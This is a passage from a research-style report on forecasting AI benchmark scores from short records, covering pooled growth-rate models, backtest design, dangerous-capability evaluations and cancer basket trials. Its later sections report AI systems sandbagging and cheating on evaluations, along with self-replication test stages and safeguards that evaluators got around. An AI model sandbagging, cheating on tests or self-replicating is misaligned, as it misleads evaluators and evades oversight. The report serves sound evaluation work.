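where m is an average taken from other benchmarks and κ is the number of answers it counts for. They compared five values of κ on 79 pairs of AI systems and benchmarks. The score was a weighted average of Brier scores after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 answers, and a constant prediction of 50% would score 0.250.

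| Weight of the borrowed average (κ) | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.202 |
| 2 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.209 |
| 32 | 0.229 |

A moderate weight was best, as the theory predicts. But replacing the borrowed average with a flat 50% gave almost the same score, 0.1996 compared with 0.2003. With m at 50% and κ at 2, the prior is uniform, so every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. The other benchmarks therefore added nothing useful about the level of the new one. This is partly because 46 of the 79 pairs had too little data for an average specific to the AI system, so their forecasts used the overall average, which is close to 50%.

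Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, found the same thing in 277 cases from the competition's benchmarks. Two priors based on other benchmarks, the average score and the AI system's own level, were each less useful than a single graded answer. On a different dataset, however, published scores on other benchmarks correctly predicted 83% of the time which of two newer AI systems would do better.

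Results on other benchmarks can thus reveal which AI system is stronger without revealing how hard a new benchmark is. This supports letting each benchmark's own data determine its level in the growth-curve model. It is not evidence on whether growth rates can be pooled, because the competition has no forecasts over time.

In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) pooled questions within a benchmark. They grouped prompts with similar wording and gave each group one success rate, estimating the number of groups from the data. They tested the method on four sets of attacks against two small language models, running each prompt 25 times.

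Grouping prompts reduced the average error by between 4% and 73%, compared with giving each prompt its own rate (no pooling) or giving them all the same rate (complete pooling). The largest reduction was on attacks that use terminal control codes, where the average error was 45.5 with either alternative and 12.2 with groups. The smallest was on attacks hidden in text for translation, where the error fell from about 22.5 to 21.7.

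The result shows that what is pooled can matter more than whether to pool everything or nothing, which is a reason to test grouping benchmarks by domain or task type. But the method pools completely within each group and predicts results from the same period, so it provides little evidence on shrinking growth rates toward a shared average.

### Technology costs and large sets of time series

Forecasters in other fields have run larger tests over time. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Farmer and Lafond studied the costs of 53 technologies. They modeled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with a steady trend and made forecasts from many past dates. They fitted a separate trend to each technology but combined the forecast errors of all the technologies to learn how errors grow with the forecast horizon.

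If the yearly noise has variance σ² and the trend comes from m yearly changes, the simplest version of their statistical model gives a forecast h years ahead an error variance of

σ²(h + h²/m).

The first term comes from future noise and the second from error in the estimated trend. When Farmer and Lafond also allowed for correlated noise, the errors of very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. A forecaster could get realistic intervals for sparse benchmarks this way without pooling their growth rates.

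The formula also shows how much pooling could help. Suppose the log-odds of a benchmark's best score behave like such a random walk, with a result every four months. After three results, m is 2. For a forecast 12 months ahead, h is 3, and the two terms are 3 and 4.5. Even perfect knowledge of the trend would remove only the second term, which would reduce the typical error by 37%. For a forecast six months ahead, the reduction would be 24%. Pooling should therefore help more with longer forecasts if the pace of progress doesn't change.

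In *Principles and algorithms for forecasting groups of time series* (2021), Montero-Manso and Hyndman compared fitting one function to a whole set of time series with fitting a separate function to each. They proved that a single function, if complex enough, can match the forecasts of separate ones even if the series are not alike. Each added series requires another separate function but does not enlarge the shared one, so a large dataset can support a more complex shared function. Simple linear functions fitted to all the series at once did very well on many datasets.

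This supports joint fitting more strongly than the studies of AI systems do, and it is consistent with Nguyen and Fithian's finding about the shared curve. But the shared function relies on each series' recent history to distinguish it from the others. A benchmark with three results has almost no history, so the function has little basis for distinguishing a fast-rising benchmark from a slow one. Montero-Manso and Hyndman's result therefore applies better to benchmarks with long records than to sparse ones, where pooling is most needed.

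### A backtest that could decide the question

A decisive backtest would treat benchmarks that now have long records as new. For each benchmark, the forecaster would keep only the first result, then the first two, and so on up to five, and each time predict the best score 6 and 12 months later, once each with a separate fit, complete pooling and partial pooling.

The three methods should use the same S-curve, allowance for noise and prior for the starting level, and differ only in how they treat the growth rate. A separate fit can't estimate a growth rate from one result, so it needs a wide prior fixed in advance. The test should also include a forecast of no change, since a method that can't beat it is of little use.

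Such simple forecasts can be hard to beat. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) backtested forecasts of how well the same AI system would do on the next year's questions, using 19 systems and 12 datasets of dated questions. Repeating the latest year's accuracy gave about a third less error than averaging all past years. Benchmark forecasting is a different task, because it predicts how new systems will do on fixed questions.

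#### Keeping the future out

Each forecast should use only scores published by the cut-off date, for all the benchmarks and not just the one being forecast. If the other benchmarks' records ran to the present, the pooled methods would be using data that already included the 2024 speed-up. Selecting scores by the AI system's release date is not enough, because evaluators often test a system on a new benchmark long after the system was released.

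Tests of language models as forecasters need special care, because the models may have seen the results in training. Shan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate the accuracy of named AI systems. On seven benchmarks from before its training cutoff, its estimates explained between 50% and 89% of the true differences between systems. On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, when given no sample questions, it ranked systems little better than sorting them by release date did.

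The forecaster should also fix the list of benchmarks, the methods and the scoring rule before looking at the results. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, recommends this kind of frozen backtest and warns against joining different versions of a benchmark. For the seven AI systems with time horizons on both the old and new versions of METR's task suite, gaps between systems on a logarithmic scale were about 1.2 times as large on the new version. A forecaster who joined the two versions could mistake part of that difference for faster progress.

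#### Choosing the scoring rule

The forecasts should be full probability distributions for the future score. For such forecasts, the log score uses the probability density at the actual result. Suppose the invented benchmark is at 10% and each method forecasts its score 12 months later. The methods' growth rates are 2.5, 1.7 and 1.5, with standard deviations of 1.2, 0.54 and 0.2. The table shows the log score for two outcomes, calculated on the log-odds scale. Lower is better, and a density above 1 gives a negative score.

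| Actual score after 12 months | Separate fit | Partial pooling | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 60% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 14.5 |

Complete pooling does best on benchmarks that rise at an ordinary pace, but a single fast-rising benchmark would cancel its advantage over partial pooling on more than a dozen ordinary ones. This is a fair penalty for an interval that is too narrow, but it means a few benchmarks could determine the result of the comparison.

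The continuous ranked probability score is less sensitive to such cases. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the score will be at most x, and the actual score is y, it equals

∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the score be at most x?" over every possible x. It is also proper, and it is in the same units as the benchmark's scores. Reporting both rules would show whether a method wins on most benchmarks or only avoids a few disasters.

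#### How many benchmarks it would take

A comparison of the methods should report each number of starting results separately, because the ranking can change with that number. The table shows the typical error in the growth rate if benchmarks follow the invented distribution (mean 1.5, spread 0.6) and have scores like those of the invented benchmark. The forecaster is assumed to know the mean and spread exactly.

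| Results so far | Separate fit | Partial pooling | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

With up to three results, partial and complete pooling are almost equally accurate, and both are far better than a separate fit. By the fifth result, the separate fit is more accurate than complete pooling. A backtest that stopped at three results could show that pooling helps, but could not easily show that partial pooling is better than giving every benchmark the average rate.

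Under these assumptions, a test would need about 12 benchmarks with three results each to show that partial pooling beats separate fits by an average of two standard errors. Showing that it beats complete pooling would take about 70 benchmarks with three results each, or 18 with five. A real test would need more, because future scores are noisy and the forecaster has to estimate the mean and the spread. The 133 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected would be a good starting point, though many have too few results or are too recent to test a forecast a year ahead.

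These numbers are also calculated as if the benchmarks were independent, but a change in the common pace of progress affects them all. After a speed-up, complete pooling would look bad on every benchmark, and separate fits would look better than they usually are. If all the cut-off dates fell in 2024, even a hundred benchmarks would mainly show how each method performs under one speed-up. The cut-off dates should therefore cover several years, including periods before and after the break in 2024. To estimate the uncertainty in the comparison, the forecaster should resample whole time periods as well as benchmarks.

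## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from short histories

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies and governments need early warning of these abilities more than of most others, but the evaluations have some of the shortest and least reliable records of any benchmarks.

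### Why the records are short

A forecaster may have little history for AISI's hardest cyber test, which is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI system tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

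AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, while the two newer systems solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI had expected the range to last much longer, according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The published record therefore goes straight from failure to success, with no intermediate scores to fit a trend line to.

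Such jumps are likely on tests that need many successful steps in a row. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If each step succeeds independently 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds only 3% of the time, but at 98% per step it succeeds 52% of the time. The log-odds of the whole attack rise twice as much as those of a single step, so a forecaster who uses the growth rate from short-task benchmarks will probably predict too slow a rise. Counting completed steps, as AISI also does for The Last Ones, gives usable scores much earlier.

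Evaluators also test few AI systems on few tasks. AISI's estimates of long cyber time horizons depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI has few human expert times for them. The trend is based on a small number of AI systems, although leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Some of the data are not public. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* draws partly on a nonpublic document from Anthropic, which included results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Outside forecasters can't pool such results with other data.

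Even when past results exist, changes in the test set-up can make them hard to compare. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best systems' 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 when evaluators raised the limit per cyber task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (the pieces of text that an AI system reads and writes). At one doubling every 4.7 months, that is equivalent to about 13 months of progress. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so the choice of budget affects the measured growth rate even if evaluators use the same budget throughout.

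### What zero successes allow

Many dangerous-capability evaluations start with a run of zeros. Setting the probability of n failures in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% gives an upper limit on the success rate p at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failed attempts, with no successes | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Zero successes in 20 attempts are therefore consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%, which is higher than the invented benchmark's latest score. A rate that high could be dangerous, because someone who can try ten times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

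The attempts must also be independent. If an AI system either always or never solves a given task, repeating the task adds no information. Ten attempts at each of two such tasks then count as two attempts, and the upper limit is 78%.

These limits leave the starting level uncertain, which affects the forecast. At a growth rate of 1.5 a year, a benchmark with a true success rate of 14% reaches 50% in about 15 months, while one at 1% takes about three years. More attempts would help distinguish these cases, but pooling growth rates would not.

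AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool for deciding how to allocate those attempts. It uses a hierarchical model to combine results across tasks and stops testing when the estimate is precise or has stopped changing. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool requires more data, because the test may be meant to detect even a single rare success. On public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97%. Evaluators could use some of the runs saved for tasks where an AI system has not yet succeeded.

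### HiBayES

AISI already uses partial pooling to analyse evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a framework of hierarchical Bayesian models for results grouped by task, subject and AI system. Like the growth-curve model, it works in log-odds, but it estimates success rates instead of growth rates. Because the models pool results, a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another.

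One reason for the framework is that safety policies often set a threshold as a single number. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a 25% score on a test of dangerous capabilities, where 24.9% is hardly safer than 25.1%. They recommend deciding by the probability that the true success rate is above the threshold. Suppose an AI system solves 3 of 20 tasks. Its score of 15% is below the threshold, but with a uniform prior there is a 19% chance that its true success rate is above 25%.

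Luettgau and colleagues say that hierarchical models give stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but their examples are larger. The first compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the second adds GPT-4o on the same benchmarks. The third has only 10 attempts per task and setting, but it covers 165 tasks from the agent benchmark GAIA and four AI systems, for a total of 11,650 results. On most GAIA tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, so the beta-binomial distribution fitted better than the binomial.

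The first example also shows how much a prior can matter when data are scarce. Its prior for the spread between subjects is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. The estimated success rates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds. With more than a thousand questions per subject, the data easily outweighed the prior. But with only 20 questions per subject and a spread of 0.1, pooling would move the coding estimate about 95% of the way to the average. A forecaster who copied this prior for a small set of dangerous-capability evaluations would pool them almost completely without intending to.

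HiBayES estimates what AI systems can do now. AISI's summary of the work, *HiBayES*, mentions two possible extensions: estimating correlations between related tasks and predicting the results of studies on how much AI helps people. Neither is a forecast of future AI systems, though the correlations would be useful for making one.

### Capability trends from AISI

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. The table converts some of the report's results to growth in log-odds. AISI reports biology scores relative to experts with PhDs, who averaged 38%, so the percentages here are calculated from that baseline.

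| Tasks | Earlier score | Later score | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks of an hour or more | under 5%, late 2023 | over 40%, mid-2025 | 1.6 |
| Self-replication | under 5%, early 2023 | over 60%, summer 2025 | 1.4 |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | just over 10%, early 2024 | 50%, late 2025 | 1.3 |
| Open-ended biology questions | about 23%, 2022 | about 61%, 2025 | 0.6 |

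These growth rates are rough because each is based on only two scores and approximate dates. The true values of the first two could be higher, since their early scores are upper limits and their later scores are lower limits. Still, the first three rates are close together even though they cover quite different skills, which gives some support for pooling them. The biology rate is lower, so a forecaster should not give every risk area the same rate.

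A high score on these tasks doesn't always mean that an AI system could cause the harm. The self-replication tasks are simplified versions of the steps an AI system would need to take to copy itself across the internet. The best systems did well at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. AISI has more direct evidence in biology. People without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet.

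Cyber abilities have grown faster since that report, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even AISI's updated trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set, so AISI could no longer estimate their time horizons precisely. AISI's tests on cyber ranges provide newer evidence, but from few runs. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from 7% to 65%.

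AISI presents its trends report as a record of progress and says it is not a forecast. It also says that its curve for cyber time horizons is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. AISI fitted this curve separately, using only its own cyber tasks.

### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic uses a common scale of ability to look for a change in the pace of AI progress. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes results from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page summarising that part of the card, reports that the internal version covers about 300 AI systems and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them unpublished. Few of Anthropic's internal results overlap with Epoch AI's public data, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

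Anthropic fitted two lines to the index over time, joined at an earlier AI system, and divided the slope of the later line by that of the earlier one. This ratio depended heavily on where the lines met.

| Lines meet at | Earlier pace, points a year | Later pace, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

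The last estimate covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, when ability rose by about 11 points. At the earlier pace, that rise would have taken more than eight months. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* takes its title from this comparison. Because the period is so short, a 3-point error in Mythos Preview's estimated ability would change the estimated pace by 18 points a year. Such an error is plausible because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview.

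Anthropic uses the index, among other things, to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic attributed the faster pace to advances by human researchers. An AI system's score reflects the research that went into building it, not what the system will contribute to later research. The index is therefore an estimate of present ability and the recent pace of progress, and is not a forecast.

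A single scale can't separate one dangerous skill from the rest, so Anthropic also runs evaluations for particular risks. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports five cyber evaluations, two of them new, as well as range testing by AISI.

Of the work described so far, only Pimpale and colleagues' prediction for Cybench forecasts scores on a dangerous-capability benchmark, and it was probably too low. Companies also have no standard method to follow. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the European Union's code of practice calls for developers to estimate risk with state-of-the-art methods but does not define them, and that experts don't agree on what they are.

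### What a short record can borrow

General ability is the most widely available source of information for these forecasts. Anthropic says it did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks, so any cyber skill the model has probably comes from general improvement. If that is true of most AI systems, a common scale of general ability can give a reasonable first forecast for a new cyber benchmark, as long as a few systems have scored above zero on it.

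Coding results are a closer match for cyber tasks, because the two fields have had similar doubling times and many cyber tasks require reading and writing code. A nested hierarchical model could therefore group cyber and coding benchmarks together. Biology and chemistry have no equally close match, because much of the relevant skill is practical laboratory work.

Human task times can also help show which failures are evidence that an AI system lacks a capability. AISI found that AI systems need more computing for tasks that take skilled people longer. They use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. The task called The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no AI system completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Failing such a task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens is almost no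 evidence of inability, so the forecaster should treat the result as missing, not as a zero.

Forecasts for openly available AI systems can use data from the leading closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open systems were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Adding this lag to the date when a closed system first showed a dangerous skill gives an approximate date when people will be able to download a system with the same skill. The forecast doesn't need a growth rate, but it assumes that the lag won't change much.

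### When borrowing goes wrong

All this borrowing assumes that a low score means low ability. On dangerous tasks, an AI system may also refuse to try. If it refuses a share r of tasks and would solve a share p of them otherwise, its score is

(1 − r) · p.

Suppose p, the success rate when a model doesn't refuse, doubles from 10% to 20% between two releases, but better safeguards raise the refusal rate r from 20% to 70%. The score falls from 8% to 6%, and a forecaster would see no progress. Refusals are also poor evidence of safety, since AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every AI system it had tested by the end of 2025. AISI disabled the safeguards for its tests on Zero Energy, and a pool of benchmarks should include only results obtained with safeguards disabled.

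An AI system can also score below its ability because evaluators give it poor instructions or tools. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave a leading system, and the system's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also reached a score of 25% with 13% of the tokens the original needed. Evaluators who use better tools each year without retesting older systems will overestimate the growth rate. If they always use weak tools, the forecast date will probably be too late.

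An AI system could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that some systems can do this subtly when told to, although by December 2025 it had not caught any doing so unprompted during its tests. Its detection methods worked less well on complex tasks, where deliberate failures are hard to tell from unintentional ones. Sandbagging would be especially damaging to pooled forecasts if it affected only dangerous tasks, because results on ordinary benchmarks would not show how to correct for it.

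A common scale can help reveal scores lowered by refusals, poor tools or sandbagging. If an AI system's general ability predicts a score of 60% on a cyber benchmark but the system scores 20%, the evaluator should check for these problems before pooling the result. Otherwise, a hierarchical model would treat the gap as ordinary variation and lower its estimates.

Developers can train an AI system to be better or worse at one skill than its general ability would predict. Training it heavily on cyber tasks can make its cyber scores rise faster than the pooled forecast. Removing dangerous material from the training data keeps scores on related tasks below the forecast. In October 2026, AISI reported that such filtering worked for openly available AI systems that model proteins, but that further training could undo it. A low score on a dangerous biology task could therefore rise quickly after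 further training, without any change in general ability.

Most of these problems make AI systems look less capable than they are. Cheating has the opposite effect, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to check successes as well as failures.

### Whether to act on the invented benchmark

Suppose the invented benchmark measures a dangerous skill, and a company will need protection in place if the score passes 50% within nine months. The latest score is 10%, so passing 50% in that time requires a growth rate above 2.9 a year. The separate fit gives a 36% chance of growth that fast, partial pooling gives 1%, and the mixture that allows for benchmarks outside the pool gives 5%.

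Suppose also that being unprepared for the danger costs 30 times as much as a needless precaution. If p is the probability of passing 50%, the expected cost of waiting is 30p and the expected cost of acting is 1 − p. Acting is cheaper when

p > 1/31, or about 3%.

The company should therefore act if it trusts the separate fit or the mixture, and wait if it trusts ordinary partial pooling. All three models use the same three scores, so the decision depends on the choice of model.

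Small changes in assumptions can also reverse the decision. The 1% estimate from partial pooling assumes that the group's mean and spread are known. If the spread is equally likely to be 0.3 or 1.2, instead of 0.6, the chance rises to about 7%. If we instead add the common error of 0.4 from changes in the pace of all AI progress, the 1% rises to just over 3%, almost exactly the threshold. In the mixture, the company should act if it starts with more than about a 12% probability that the benchmark doesn't belong in the pool. Three scores provide little evidence on whether that probability should be 5% or 20%.

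Whether to act also depends on how much worse a missed danger would be than a needless precaution. Under the separate fit, acting is justified if a missed danger is more than about twice as bad. The threshold is about 21 times as bad under the mixture and about 90 times under partial pooling. All three methods may lead to the same decision about a minor precaution, such as running more tests. They are more likely to lead to different decisions about a disruptive one, such as delaying a release.

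### False alarms and missed dangers

A company that monitors many benchmarks should consider how often each method would be wrong. It might have 1,000 benchmarks in the same position as the invented one, each with three results and a latest score of 10%, and act on a benchmark whenever a method puts its chance of passing 50% within nine months above 3.2%. The first table assumes that all 1,000 growth rates come from the invented distribution, with a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.6, in which case about nine benchmarks will pass 50% within the nine months.

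| Method | False alarms | Missed dangers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit | 713 | 0.2 | 720 |
| Partial pooling | 49 | 5.8 | 220 |
| Mixture | 295 | 1.9 | 350 |

The separate fit misses almost no dangers because it raises an alarm for nearly three-quarters of the benchmarks, so a company would soon ignore it. Partial pooling has the lowest loss, although it misses about two-thirds of the dangers. The mixture's extra caution isn't worthwhile here, because never acting would give a lower loss, about 260.

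Now suppose 200 of the 1,000 benchmarks don't belong in the pool, and their growth rates have a spread of 2 instead of 0.6. About 54 benchmarks will pass 50% in time, most of them from these 200.

| Method | False alarms | Missed dangers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit | 650 | 0.6 | 670 |
| Partial pooling | 46 | 24 | 770 |
| Mixture | 270 | 6.4 | 460 |

Partial pooling now performs worst of the three, since it pulls the estimates for fast-rising benchmarks toward an average that doesn't apply to them. The mixture does best, as expected when its assumptions are exactly right. Whether ordinary partial pooling is a good choice for safety decisions therefore depends on how common such outliers are, and the records of dangerous-capability evaluations are too short to estimate that.

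### The parallel debate in cancer trials

Cancer researchers have argued about the same trade-off for more than a decade. A basket trial tests one drug on several types of cancer that share a feature, such as a genetic mutation. *Frequentist Identification of Effective Baskets via the Generalized Information Criteria* explains that some cancers are too rare for a separate trial to have enough statistical power, so researchers want to borrow results from the other types. But cancers with the same mutation may respond differently to the drug, and *Basket trials in oncology*, a systematic review, warns that simply combining all the types can increase false positives.

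In 2013, the statisticians Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn questioned whether borrowing was useful in these trials. They argued that ten or fewer groups usually provide too little information to determine how much borrowing is appropriate. The eight-schools example has the same problem, and so would a pool of only dangerous-capability evaluations.

Supporters of borrowing responded with more flexible methods, including Neuenschwander and colleagues' mixture. The review found 41 papers on methods for basket trials, 28 of them Bayesian. But the disagreement has continued. A decade after Freidlin and Korn, *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* still described a trade-off in which borrowing can improve power and precision in small samples but also bias estimates and inflate error rates.

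Researchers usually measure that trade-off by choosing several sets of true response rates, simulating trials under each and counting the errors. *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* illustrates this with four types of cancer and a reference response rate of 20%. Suppose each type has 25 patients and an effective drug raises the response rate to 40%. The drug is approved for a type if there is a more than 95% probability that the type's response rate is above 20%. The table gives approximate error rates, calculated with normal distributions. Those for partial pooling are based on a spread of 8 percentage points between types, which gives each type's own data a weight of one half.

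| True situation | What the trial does | Separate | Partial pooling | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works for all four types | Approves it for a given type | 76% | 93% | over 99% |
| Drug works for none | Approves it for at least one | 19% | 8% | 5% |
| Drug works for three | Approves it for the fourth | 5% | 30% | 96% |
| Drug works for one | Approves it for that one | 76% | 63% | 36% |

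Partial pooling improves both results when the types are alike (first two rows) but worsens them when one type differs from the other three. The last row is the closest parallel to a single dangerous capability that rises much faster than the rest. In that case, partial pooling misses the exception more often than separate tests do.

The second row also matters for companies that run many evaluations. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* distinguishes the error rate for one group from the chance of at least one error anywhere in the trial. If a company runs ten independent evaluations, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

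Drug regulators worry most about approving a treatment that doesn't work, but with a dangerous capability, the worse mistake is to miss it. An evaluator could compensate by requiring less certainty before raising an alarm. In the cancer example, lowering the required probability from 95% to 90% lets partial pooling find the single exception 76% of the time, as often as separate tests do. But at that threshold, partial pooling also approves the drug for each of the other three types about 15% of the time, compared with 5% for separate tests.
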